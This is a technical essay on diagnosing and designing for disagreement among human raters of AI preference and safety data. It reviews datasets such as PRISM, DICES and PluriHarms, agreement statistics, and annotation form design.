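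The refusal class itself seems to contain two crossing label schemes. "Safety" and "capabilities" are reasons for a refusal, while the other two causes are based on how many of the responses are refusals. Safety appears in the MultiPref sample but not in the HelpSteer2 sample, perhaps because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset.

Three of the researchers independently assigned causes to 50 new examples from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. The researchers often disagreed about how to apply their own taxonomy, so the percentages are rough.

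Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual inclinations rather than errors. The low share of errors supports this conclusion, but one judgement per annotator isn't enough to show that an inclination is stable. Someone who chose the short necklace answer might have chosen the long one a day later.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded choices are not preferences at all. They divide annotation responses into four kinds:

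- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and gives one because the form requires it. The idea goes back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.
- A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so another wording or occasion can produce another answer.
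- A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when a rater misunderstands it.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, an annotator gave two identical replies from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand.

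| Kind of response | Cases | Example | One annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

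Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that the taxonomy captures something real, but it is weak evidence. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they could imagine no preference about such an exchange, so the result is close to true by definition. They also required the same prompt, reply and model, but apparently not the same earlier conversation, and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a fine opening but would be odd in the middle of a conversation. Because they picked only cases with large gaps, the 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

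To study wording effects, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so they picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent in substance. On those three, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. The share more than 30 points apart was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

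One annotator gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other asks for a plan to maximise power output and suppress automatic shutdown. She may have classed one as sabotage and the other as engineering. If so, the wording changed which category she put the request in, and the gap doesn't show erratic scoring within one category. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might decide differently.

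The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of her ratings. They counted annotators with an above-median ratio as inconsistent. This measure doesn't test whether annotators rate repeated items the same way. Li and colleagues built the prompts to run from benign to clearly harmful, so an annotator who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones will also have a high variance.

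The headline figure is also uncertain. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make about 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing the less consistent half. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts, with 64% at the middle three of eleven harm levels, and verdicts on such prompts change easily.

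Annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as the shift that filtering causes, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about half as much. They are right that the errors may not cancel out, since inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient. Some of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates nearly everything in a theme as very harmful has little room to vary.

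Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a better noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment. For example, a team should drop a non-attitude but fix the form that produced an artifact. Another objection is that errors average out over many judgements. They reply that systematic errors don't. A third is that the annotators were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with content and wording. This shows that inattention is not the whole explanation, though people who pass a check can still lose focus later in a repetitive task.

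On the remaining objections, they concede that full testing is expensive and that nobody knows the minimum that would help. They also accept that human feedback may matter less as developers train on tasks with checkable answers, although it remains central to safety and personalisation. It is still unknown how common these problems are in other datasets and whether filtering on consistency produces a better reward model.

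For crossing criteria, the most important part of the paper is a limit on its own method. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each can apply her own reading consistently, giving the same answer when an item returns or someone rewords it, and so pass every consistency check. If A and B saw the deposit conversation again next month, A would choose the legal steps again and B would choose the sympathy. A team that kept only consistent raters would keep them both and would not know that they were answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a real difference in values may call for personalised models, while a difference in how people read the criterion calls for a better form.

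### Repeat some items first

A diagnosis should still start with consistency checks, because every later step depends on how often raters make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They suggest leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each.

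Suppose a rater answers a yes/no question and gives the wrong answer by her own standards with probability s, independently each time. She repeats herself when she is right both times or wrong both times:

r = (1 − s)² + s²

A rater who slips on 5% of her judgements repeats herself 90.5% of the time, and one who slips on 20% repeats herself 68% of the time. The same-side rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was also 68%. Because of that result, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the participant had called one response "much" better, which left 291 of 821 judgements.

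Twenty repeated items give only a rough estimate of one rater's slip rate. A rater who slips on 5% of items would repeat her original label on about 18 of the 20, and one who slips on 10% would do so on about 16. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The team can pool the repeats across raters to estimate a typical slip rate and use the individual figures only to spot extreme cases.

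### Cross-tabulate pairs of raters and read both disagreement cells

The next step is to make a two-by-two table for each pair of raters, which requires some items that both have labeled. A shared block of 100 conversations would be enough, and would cost $50 per rater at $0.50 per conversation. An average over all raters can hide which pairs disagree. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which presents a statistical framework for human labeling, certain pairs of raters consistently agreed or disagreed in a way that item difficulty alone did not explain.

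In the 100-conversation example, the smaller disagreement cell holds 10 conversations for B and none for C, but slips would add a few to each. If each rater slips independently 5% of the time, C is expected to mark about 3 conversations that A leaves unmarked:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.05² + 50 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 3

The first term covers conversations that both would mark, where A slips. The second covers those that only A would mark, where both slip. The third covers those that neither would mark, where C slips. The same calculation for B gives about 12.

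| Slips per rater | Repeats own answer | Only C marks (shifted cut-off) | Only B marks (crossing criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 82% | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 68% | 11.2 | 17.2 |

At a slip rate of 5%, slips would put eight or more conversations in C's cell only about once in a hundred batches, so a count of 12 is strong evidence of crossing criteria. At 20%, a shifted cut-off alone would put about 11 there. A count of 11 or 12 could therefore lead a team to opposite conclusions depending on the slip rate, which is why the repeats come first.

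In practice, a rater's mistakes probably cluster near that rater's cut-off instead of being spread evenly. This makes the diagnosis easier for A and C, because the conversations C might mark by mistake are fairly serious legal ones. A marks those without hesitation, so they don't end up in the smaller cell.

Somebody should also read the conversations in both cells. With a 5% slip rate, about nine of the 12 conversations that only B marks would be messages from distressed people with no legal question, and the other three would have little in common. A reader would quickly notice the theme in B's cell but wouldn't find one in C's.

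Raters who use the same criteria but weight them differently can also fill the smaller cell, so a full one doesn't prove that their criteria differ. Suppose both raters score law and distress from 0 to 1 and mark a conversation if the weighted sum reaches 0.5. A gives law a weight of 0.7 and distress 0.3, and B does the reverse. A calm legal question that scores 0.9 for law and 0.1 for distress gets 0.66 from A and 0.34 from B, so only A marks it. A message about loneliness with the scores reversed gets 0.34 from A and 0.66 from B, so only B marks it. The table would be the same if A considered only law and B considered only distress.

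To tell these apart, the team can change one attribute and keep the other fixed. For example, it could show B a mildly distressed user (0.3) twice, once with no legal problem and once with a serious one. With B's weights, the total rises from 0.21 to 0.51, and she marks only the second case. A rater who considers only distress gives the same answer both times. The distinction is worth testing because raters with different weights already share a list of criteria and only have to agree on how much each one counts.

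### Ask for reasons, or for a free sort

Tables of labels don't show when both raters mark a conversation for different reasons, as with the deposit conversation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) measures agreement on reasons separately from agreement on labels in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It sorts annotators' written explanations into categories of reasoning, then computes one kappa for agreement on reasons among items where the labels match and another for agreement on labels among items where the reasons match. Annotators who gave the same kind of reason were very likely to give the same label, and the reasons varied more than the labels. For "sensitive", a low kappa on the reasons behind matching labels would suggest that the raters agree partly by coincidence.

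Raters can also assess each other's reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels on 500 inference items, then judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. An annotator who rejects her own explanation has found an error. After these errors were removed, items still had 1.50 different labels on average, or 1.28 when colleagues' judgments were also taken into account. Many items therefore had more than one defensible answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for such cases, because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right.

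A team can use the same method on the two disagreement cells. Suppose A explains that she marked a conversation because the user might lose her flat, and B, who did not mark it, reads this. B's reply says a lot about the cause:

- "I missed that" points to a slip.
- "That counts, but it isn't serious enough" points to a shifted cut-off.
- "That's true, but it has nothing to do with being sensitive" points to crossing criteria.
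- "That matters, but I'd give more weight to how she feels" points to different weights.

People sometimes invent a reason after the fact, so the raters' replies are more credible when they match the pattern in the cells. The team should also collect the replies before discussing the guidelines with the raters, who may otherwise repeat what they have just heard.

In a free sort, each rater divides perhaps 40 conversations into as many groups as she likes, then names the groups. The instructions don't use the word "sensitive". A might make groups for housing, employment and debt, while B might make them for frightened, angry and calm users. This takes longer than writing a few reasons, but it can reveal distinctions that nobody on the team thought to ask about.

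### Test for differential item functioning

Reasons and sorts suggest which attributes matter, and the team can then check its guess on all the labels. Test designers have a method for a similar problem. A test question shows differential item functioning if people from two groups who are equal on the trait being tested have different chances of answering it in a given way. *Position* (2025), an argument against giving AI systems tests made for humans, quotes the formal condition for a measure without this defect, known as measurement invariance:

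F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the answer, ξ is the underlying trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know the trait, also knowing the group should not help us predict the answer. In annotation, the trait belongs to the conversation and the groups can be raters. But a strict rater such as C would fail this condition everywhere, so we first have to allow for strictness.

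Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do this with a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. They use it on ratings of hateful comments, where people or language models answer ten questions about each comment. The log-odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one are

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where θ_n is how hateful comment n is, δ_i is how hard it is to answer "yes" to question i, α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the threshold for answer k. A high α means a strict rater, like a high cut-off in Verheyen and Storms's model.

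Suppose the log-odds that A marks a conversation are 2 for a grave legal problem and 0 for a mild one, or probabilities of 88% and 50%. If C's severity is 2 points higher than A's, C marks them with probabilities of 50% and 12%. That one number describes the whole difference between A and C, but no single number can describe how B differs from A, because B is less likely than A to mark calm legal questions and more likely to mark messages about loneliness. The model then needs an extra term for each combination of rater and kind of conversation, and a large term indicates differential functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol fit such terms for combinations of rater and survey question.

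The method also works when the raters are models. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they treated particular questions. A scale built from the models' answers alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. The models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.76, even though the thresholds between its five answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably require a more violent comment.

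Test designers usually compare demographic groups, which may miss most of what matters in annotation. In PluriHarms, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in harm ratings, while annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Li and colleagues regard these small effects as systematic, and note that most of the variance in their data lies between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of annotators' characteristics and the language of the items, concludes that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to certain items, rather than from annotator characteristics or items alone. It therefore makes more sense to group raters by their answers first, as Verheyen and Storms did with their students, and then look at demographics.

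Ghafouri and colleagues put tests for differential functioning in their most expensive tier, which adds 50% or more to the cost of annotation and includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators. That expense is reasonable for a dataset that many others will use, but a smaller team can learn a good deal by having all its raters label the same 100 conversations and collecting a page of their reasons.

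### Measure the distance between raters' categories

Kappa requires both raters to use the same labels. After a free sort, rater A's "housing" pile has no counterpart among rater B's piles. In 1974, Brennan and Light proposed a measure that doesn't need shared labels, for observers who sort people into categories that nobody defined in advance. It is based on pairs of items. The observers agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart, whatever they call the groups. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which they agree.

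Suppose rater A sorts six conversations into law (1, 2, 3), health (4, 5) and other (6), and rater B sorts them into distressed (1, 4) and calm (2, 3, 5, 6). Both raters put 2 and 3 together, and both keep five other pairs apart. They agree on 6 of the 15 pairs, so the Rand index is 0.4.

The Rand index is less useful for yes/no labels because, with two yes/no schemes, it depends only on raw agreement. A pair of conversations is a mismatch exactly when the raters agree on one and disagree on the other, so A and B have 60 × 40 = 2,400 mismatches in 4,950 pairs, and A and C have the same number. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance given the group sizes, barely distinguishes A and B's disagreement from A and C's.

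| Pair (invented figures) | Kappa | Rand index | Adjusted Rand index | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, crossing criteria | 0.2 | 0.515 | 0.03 | 1.81 bits |
| A and C, shifted cut-off | 0.2 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 1.25 bits |

Variation of information does separate them. It adds the uncertainty that remains about the second rater's label once we know the first rater's, and the uncertainty that remains the other way round:

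VI = H(second | first) + H(first | second)

For A and B this is 0.846 + 0.965 = 1.81 bits, and for A and C it is 0.361 + 0.892 = 1.25 bits. It is 0 when two raters group the items identically, even if they name the groups differently. If one rater's groups only subdivide the other's, one of the two terms is 0, so the measure works well for free sorts in which some raters make finer piles than others.

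The gap between 1.81 and 1.25 arises partly because C rarely marks anything, and rare labels leave less to be uncertain about. The distances are 96% and 85% of the highest values possible given how often each rater uses each label. The measure also can't identify the kind of disagreement, so a team still needs the disagreement cells to find out why two raters differ. For example, two raters who each mark 20 conversations, 18 of them the same, are only 0.46 bits apart, even though their criteria cross slightly if the other four conversations are not slips.

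When raters may tick several labels for one item, measuring their disagreement means comparing sets of labels. MASI, which Passonneau introduced in 2006, gives partial credit for overlap. It multiplies two numbers. The first is the number of labels the sets share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. The second is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance between the sets is 1 minus the product.

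| First rater ticks | Second rater ticks | Shared / all labels | Second factor | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| legal, distress | legal, distress | 2/2 | 1 | 0 |
| legal | legal, distress | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| legal, money, housing | legal, money, distress | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| legal | distress | 0/2 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same overlap, but MASI assigns a larger distance when each set has a label the other lacks than when one set contains the other. To get an overall figure, researchers usually put these distances into Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed distance to the distance expected by chance. Using this method on their ten causes, Zhang and colleagues got 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. These are somewhat higher than the kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, which gave no credit for partly matching sets.

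MASI compares the label sets of raters A and B one item at a time, so an average over a batch can hide which rater ticked more labels. The average distance can be the same whether B's set contains A's on every item or B's set is larger on half the items and A's on the other half. In the first case, B may tick boxes more readily. To tell the two cases apart, the team has to count which labels each rater leaves out.

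## Designing labels that can hold more than one categorisation

Once a team knows that raters A and B mean different things by "sensitive", it can train both to use the same reading or change the form to record both readings. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a team should make this choice deliberately, because it determines what the labels can be used for.

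### Prescriptive and descriptive schemes

Under a prescriptive scheme, raters apply the one reading given in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it, while under a descriptive scheme they give their own judgement. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. In the deposit case, if a tenants' advice service has decided that its assistant always gives practical steps first, it should train its raters in that rule. A company that builds a general assistant and doesn't know what upset tenants want would learn more by letting A and B answer for themselves.

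To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Asked to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

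The short definition did no better than asking for personal feelings, and those two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Raters with only a definition probably fell back on their own views. Judging by the figures, the rarer label made up about 20% of judgements in the first two groups and 17% in the third. The detailed guidelines hardly changed how often raters used each label, but they led raters to agree more on which posts each label fit.

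A project that never chooses usually ends up with something like the short definition. Suppose half the raters share A's reading of "sensitive" and half share B's, and one randomly chosen rater labels each conversation in the earlier batch of 100. On average, they mark all 20 conversations that are both legal and distressed, 15 of the 30 calm legal ones and 5 of the 10 that involve only distress. Whether the team wanted A's reading or B's, an average of 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. The labels don't work as a survey of raters' views either, because some raters were guessing what the team meant instead of giving their own view.

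Prescriptive and descriptive labelling both take a lot of work. Prescriptive guidelines have to cover almost every case, and somebody has to choose which interpretation raters follow, perhaps without consulting the people it affects. In return, every disagreement points to a rater's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. In a descriptive project, a disagreement may be a slip or a sincere difference, so the team still needs repeated items to help tell them apart. It also needs many raters, because if 10 raters split evenly on an item, the margin of error on that 50% is about 31 percentage points. Even with 100 raters, it is about 10.

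A team can also make the choice separately for each question. For example, it can give all raters the same definition of a legal matter, then ask which response each of them personally prefers. This works as long as the raters know which kind of question they are answering and the team records it.

### Separate questions for each criterion

In the deposit project, the team could replace "Is this conversation sensitive?" with "Is there a legal matter?" and "Is the user in distress?" In the batch of 100, raters would answer yes to the first question 50 times and to the second 30 times, reproducing A's and B's old labels respectively. If the team later defines "sensitive" as a yes to either question, it can count 60 conversations from these answers, or 20 if it requires a yes to both.

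A single list of categories causes trouble when more than one of them can apply to the same item. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used set of preference data. For the audit, annotators labeled 400 items a second time as unhelpful, harmful or acceptable. The totals barely changed, from 184 to 183 unhelpful and from 162 to 170 harmful, and the audit treats this stability as a sign of reliability. But kappa was only 0.50, which with these totals means that about 120 of the 400 items changed category. When one annotator called a response harmful and another called it unhelpful, both could have been right, and they could have agreed if harmfulness and unhelpfulness had been separate questions.

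Tick boxes also allow several labels, but an empty box could mean that the rater rejected the criterion or that she never considered it. Separate yes/no questions remove that doubt but take longer to answer. One label per conversation is still reasonable when the conversation has to go to exactly one place, such as a legal team or a crisis team. Even then, the labelling team can ask separate questions and apply a written priority rule afterwards, which it can change without collecting new labels.

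Google's DICES dataset (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this on a larger scale. Raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations by answering separate questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater's overall rating is "unsafe" if they answered yes to any question. Two raters can therefore both rate a conversation "unsafe" for unrelated reasons, but the dataset includes their individual answers, so anyone can see whether their reasons differed.

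The 350 conversations in one part of DICES also have a label from a safety expert, and the expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. Only the expert called 30% unsafe, and only the majority called 4% unsafe. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the experts using a stricter cut-off. Majority voting may also explain part of it, since a conversation that 40% of raters call unsafe still counts as safe.

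Narrower questions reduce the problem of crossing criteria but don't eliminate it, because raters can still disagree about what "distress" means, just as they can about a rubric criterion.

### "Does not fit" and "cannot tell"

Raters need a way to record that no category fits, which can happen for at least two reasons. If a user asks how to word a complaint to a neighbor, a rater may understand the conversation and still find that no category covers it. If a user writes "I can't do this anymore" and the form leaves out the earlier messages, the rater can't tell whether the user is in distress. The team can fix the first problem with a new category and the second with more context. If raters file both under "other", the team has to read every one of those conversations to find out which fix each needs.

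Both kinds of answer appear in existing datasets. DICES has an "other" option for unlisted concerns and an "unsure" answer to each safety question. It also has an opening question on whether the conversation is in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. PRISM, the dataset of 100-point ratings from the last section, has an N/A option for statements irrelevant to the conversation.

Combining a rater's answers into one overall rating can hide her "unsure" answers. In DICES, the overall rating is "unsure" only if she answered "unsure" to at least one question and "yes" to none. About 6% of overall ratings are "unsure", but raters may have been unsure about individual questions more often. Some raters will also choose "unsure" because it is quick. A team can compare how often each rater uses it, or ask raters for a few words on what information was missing.

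### Ties, sliders and response sets

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, and 45 prefer the first, 15 prefer the second and 40 have no preference. If the form has no tie option and the 40 choose at random, the result is about 65 to 35. The numbers would be the same if all 100 had real preferences that split 65 to 35. A tie option separates the two cases, but a tie could mean that both responses were good or that both were useless.

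PRISM uses a slider for each response, running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and hides the number from the rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose it partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. A slider also shows how strongly someone prefers a response. Kirk and colleagues accept that the task is more demanding, the answers are noisier, and the scores are harder to compare between people.

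With a response set, the rater marks every response she considers defensible. Suppose A and B each accept both responses to the deposit conversation, although they prefer different ones. The assistant could then give either response, and both raters would accept it. If A rejects the sympathetic response and B rejects the practical one, the developer needs a third response that is both sympathetic and practical. A forced choice would produce the same data in both situations. A team can also reuse the sets as reference answers when it scores an automated judge.

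Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, illustrate the idea with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so the answer depends on which event a person counts from. If raters must pick one date, the other disappears from the training target even if most of them would have accepted it.

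The independence question is only an illustration, but the study behind it used local topics on which Malaysians might disagree, such as language policy, religion and working conditions. The team generated prompts from recurring topics in online discussions on Malaysian platforms and had three language models answer each prompt. For each of the 107 prompts, three of the 20 Malaysian participants, assigned at random, marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none.

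Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. On 225 of 321 occasions (70%), a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the additional responses with this support "hidden consensus", because a rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them. For one prompt, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about using Malay in a private company, and two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and office communication.

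These results have a simpler explanation, which is that participants were lenient. If each of them accepted any response with a probability of 65%, regardless of its content, we would expect almost the same pattern:

| Responses accepted by at least two of three | Prompts observed | Prompts expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.4 |
| One | 21 | 18.4 |
| Two or three | 85 | 86.1 |

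Chua and colleagues test this objection by calculating what share of each participant's acceptances went to responses with majority support. The shares ranged from 71% to 100%, and were not noticeably lower for participants who accepted more responses (r = −0.09, p = 0.71). But a participant's own vote counts toward the majority, so only one of the other two participants has to agree. If participants accepted responses at random, this would happen 88% of the time for generous and strict participants alike, so the check can't rule out leniency.

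The written reasons are better evidence that people accepted responses on different grounds, but the paper quotes only a few examples. A team that wants to use response sets could add a clearly poor response to some prompts and see who accepts it. It could also repeat some prompts, since a rater who accepts at random will often change her answers.

A second finding depends on how the researchers broke ties. When they kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, the response in position A won 57 times, B won 36 times and C won 14 times. Yet the three had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73), so A's lead seems to come from the selection rule. On 44 prompts, responses tied for most accepted, and the paper allows an arbitrary choice among them. If ties went to the earlier letter, this alone would favor A.

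The study was also small. With three raters per prompt, two people make a majority, and because assignment was random, a question about Sabah might not have reached anyone from Sabah. Chua and colleagues think 79% is therefore probably an underestimate, but leniency among raters would inflate it. The study shows that raters will readily accept several responses when the form lets them, which a forced choice would have hidden. It doesn't show that discarding accepted responses makes an assistant worse, because the researchers trained no reward model.

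### A second threshold for acceptability

An acceptability question becomes more informative with a second, higher threshold, such as "Is this response good?" Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give a mathematical reason. They assume that the value people see in a response follows a normal distribution with average r and standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second is then

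P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the first response wins 76% of the time. If we multiply all four numbers by ten, it still wins 76% of the time. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether raters differ a little about two similar responses or a lot about two very different ones.

With two thresholds, τ₁ for "acceptable" and τ₂ for "good", the spread follows from the share of raters who place the response above each:

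s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are those shares converted to standard deviations. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters find the practical response acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0 and the spread is 1. If 69% find the sympathetic response acceptable and 50% find it good, the spread is 2. Both responses have an average of 1, but raters are more divided about the sympathetic one.

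In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took these labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, because preference datasets rarely include them. The normal distribution would also fit poorly if raters split into two groups, one that loves the sympathetic response and one that rejects it. The raw shares would still show that a third of raters find it unacceptable.

### Asking which category the rater used

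Annotators A and B can agree that the user has a legal problem and is distressed, but still compare the responses by different criteria. The form can include a question such as "What kind of help does this user mainly need?", with the options "practical steps", "emotional support", "both equally", "something else" and "cannot tell".

If raters answer this question before they choose a response, they tell the team how they see the conversation without having a choice to defend. But the question may also make them think about a distinction they would have ignored, and so change their choice. If they answer afterwards, the question doesn't affect the choice, but they may make up a category to fit what they chose. A team can measure the effect of the order by randomly varying it on part of the data. With 200 judgements in each order, a difference of about ten percentage points in how often raters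 choose the practical response would be too large to attribute to chance.

A general questionnaire at the start of a project is a poor substitute. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important factuality, safety, creativity and other qualities were to them, both before their conversations and again after each one. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain this. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that B's stated priorities describe her judgement of the deposit pair.

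In a prescriptive project, the team can ask raters which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that ordinary annotation loses the link between a guideline and the items raters applied it to, and proposes recording the guideline with the label. For the deposit conversation, this record would show that A and B chose the same label for different reasons.

The responses also have to differ in the relevant way. If both responses to the deposit conversation listed legal steps, A and B would choose on length or tone, and their choices would not show their different priorities. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem in 21 language models. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses that reflected different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. But when they generated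 four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. These percentages are approximate because an automated judge classified the responses, with an accuracy of 80–91% on labeled examples. The equivalent for the deposit project would be to request one practical response, one sympathetic response and one that combines them.

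### What the extra questions cost

Raters in the smaller part of DICES had 16 safety questions per conversation and typically took two minutes for the whole form. That is about 7.5 seconds per question, including reading time. At that rate, adding two questions for 10,000 conversations with three raters each would take 125 hours. At $15 an hour, the rate for PluriHarms, this is $1,875. If each judgement otherwise costs $0.50, the two questions add 12.5% to the budget. Written reasons take longer, so a team may want them for only a sample.

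Rater fatigue is a larger concern. At two minutes per conversation, each DICES rater needed almost 12 hours to rate all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average, and Kirk and colleagues kept the models' responses to about 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue.

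A form can skip questions that don't apply. For instance, it could ask about the user's main need only if the rater has said that the conversation involves both a legal matter and distress, as 20 of the 100 conversations would. But raters may notice that answering "no" gets them through the form faster. A team can reduce this temptation by asking all the yes/no questions before any follow-ups.

Extra questions also spread the data more thinly. Two yes/no questions produce up to four combinations of answers, five produce up to 32, and DICES's 16 could produce 65,536. A team needs about 100 independent judgements to estimate how often people prefer one response over another, to within ten percentage points, for a single combination. If that combination covers 10% of conversations and each conversation gets one judgement, the team has to collect about 1,000 judgements. A question is worth adding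 only if the team might treat conversations differently depending on the answer.

### What current datasets keep

Four datasets let researchers connect individual answers to an anonymous rater, but they differ in most other respects.

| Dataset | What raters do | Raters per item | Reasons | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Rate responses on a slider | 1 | One comment per conversation | Demographics, stated preferences, self-description |
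| DICES, smaller part | Answer 16 safety questions | 123 | The "yes" answers | Gender, ethnicity, age group |
| Community Alignment | Choose the best of four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Written, for 44% of comparisons | Country, age, gender, ethnicity |
| PluriHarms | Rate the harm of a prompt | 100 | None described | 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures |

PRISM has the richest information about its raters, but participants wrote their own prompts, so researchers can't compare two people's ratings of the same response. In PluriHarms and the smaller part of DICES, every rater judged every item, so a researcher can cross-tabulate any pair of raters, but neither dataset records which response a rater prefers. Community Alignment, which Zhang and Milli's team built after their survey, comes closest to what the deposit project needs, because many people chose among the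 same responses and often explained why. Its raters still had to pick one response of four, so the data doesn't show which others they would have accepted.

Wang and colleagues also collected written reasons for HelpSteer3-Preference, but their filter removed the answers most useful for studying disagreement.

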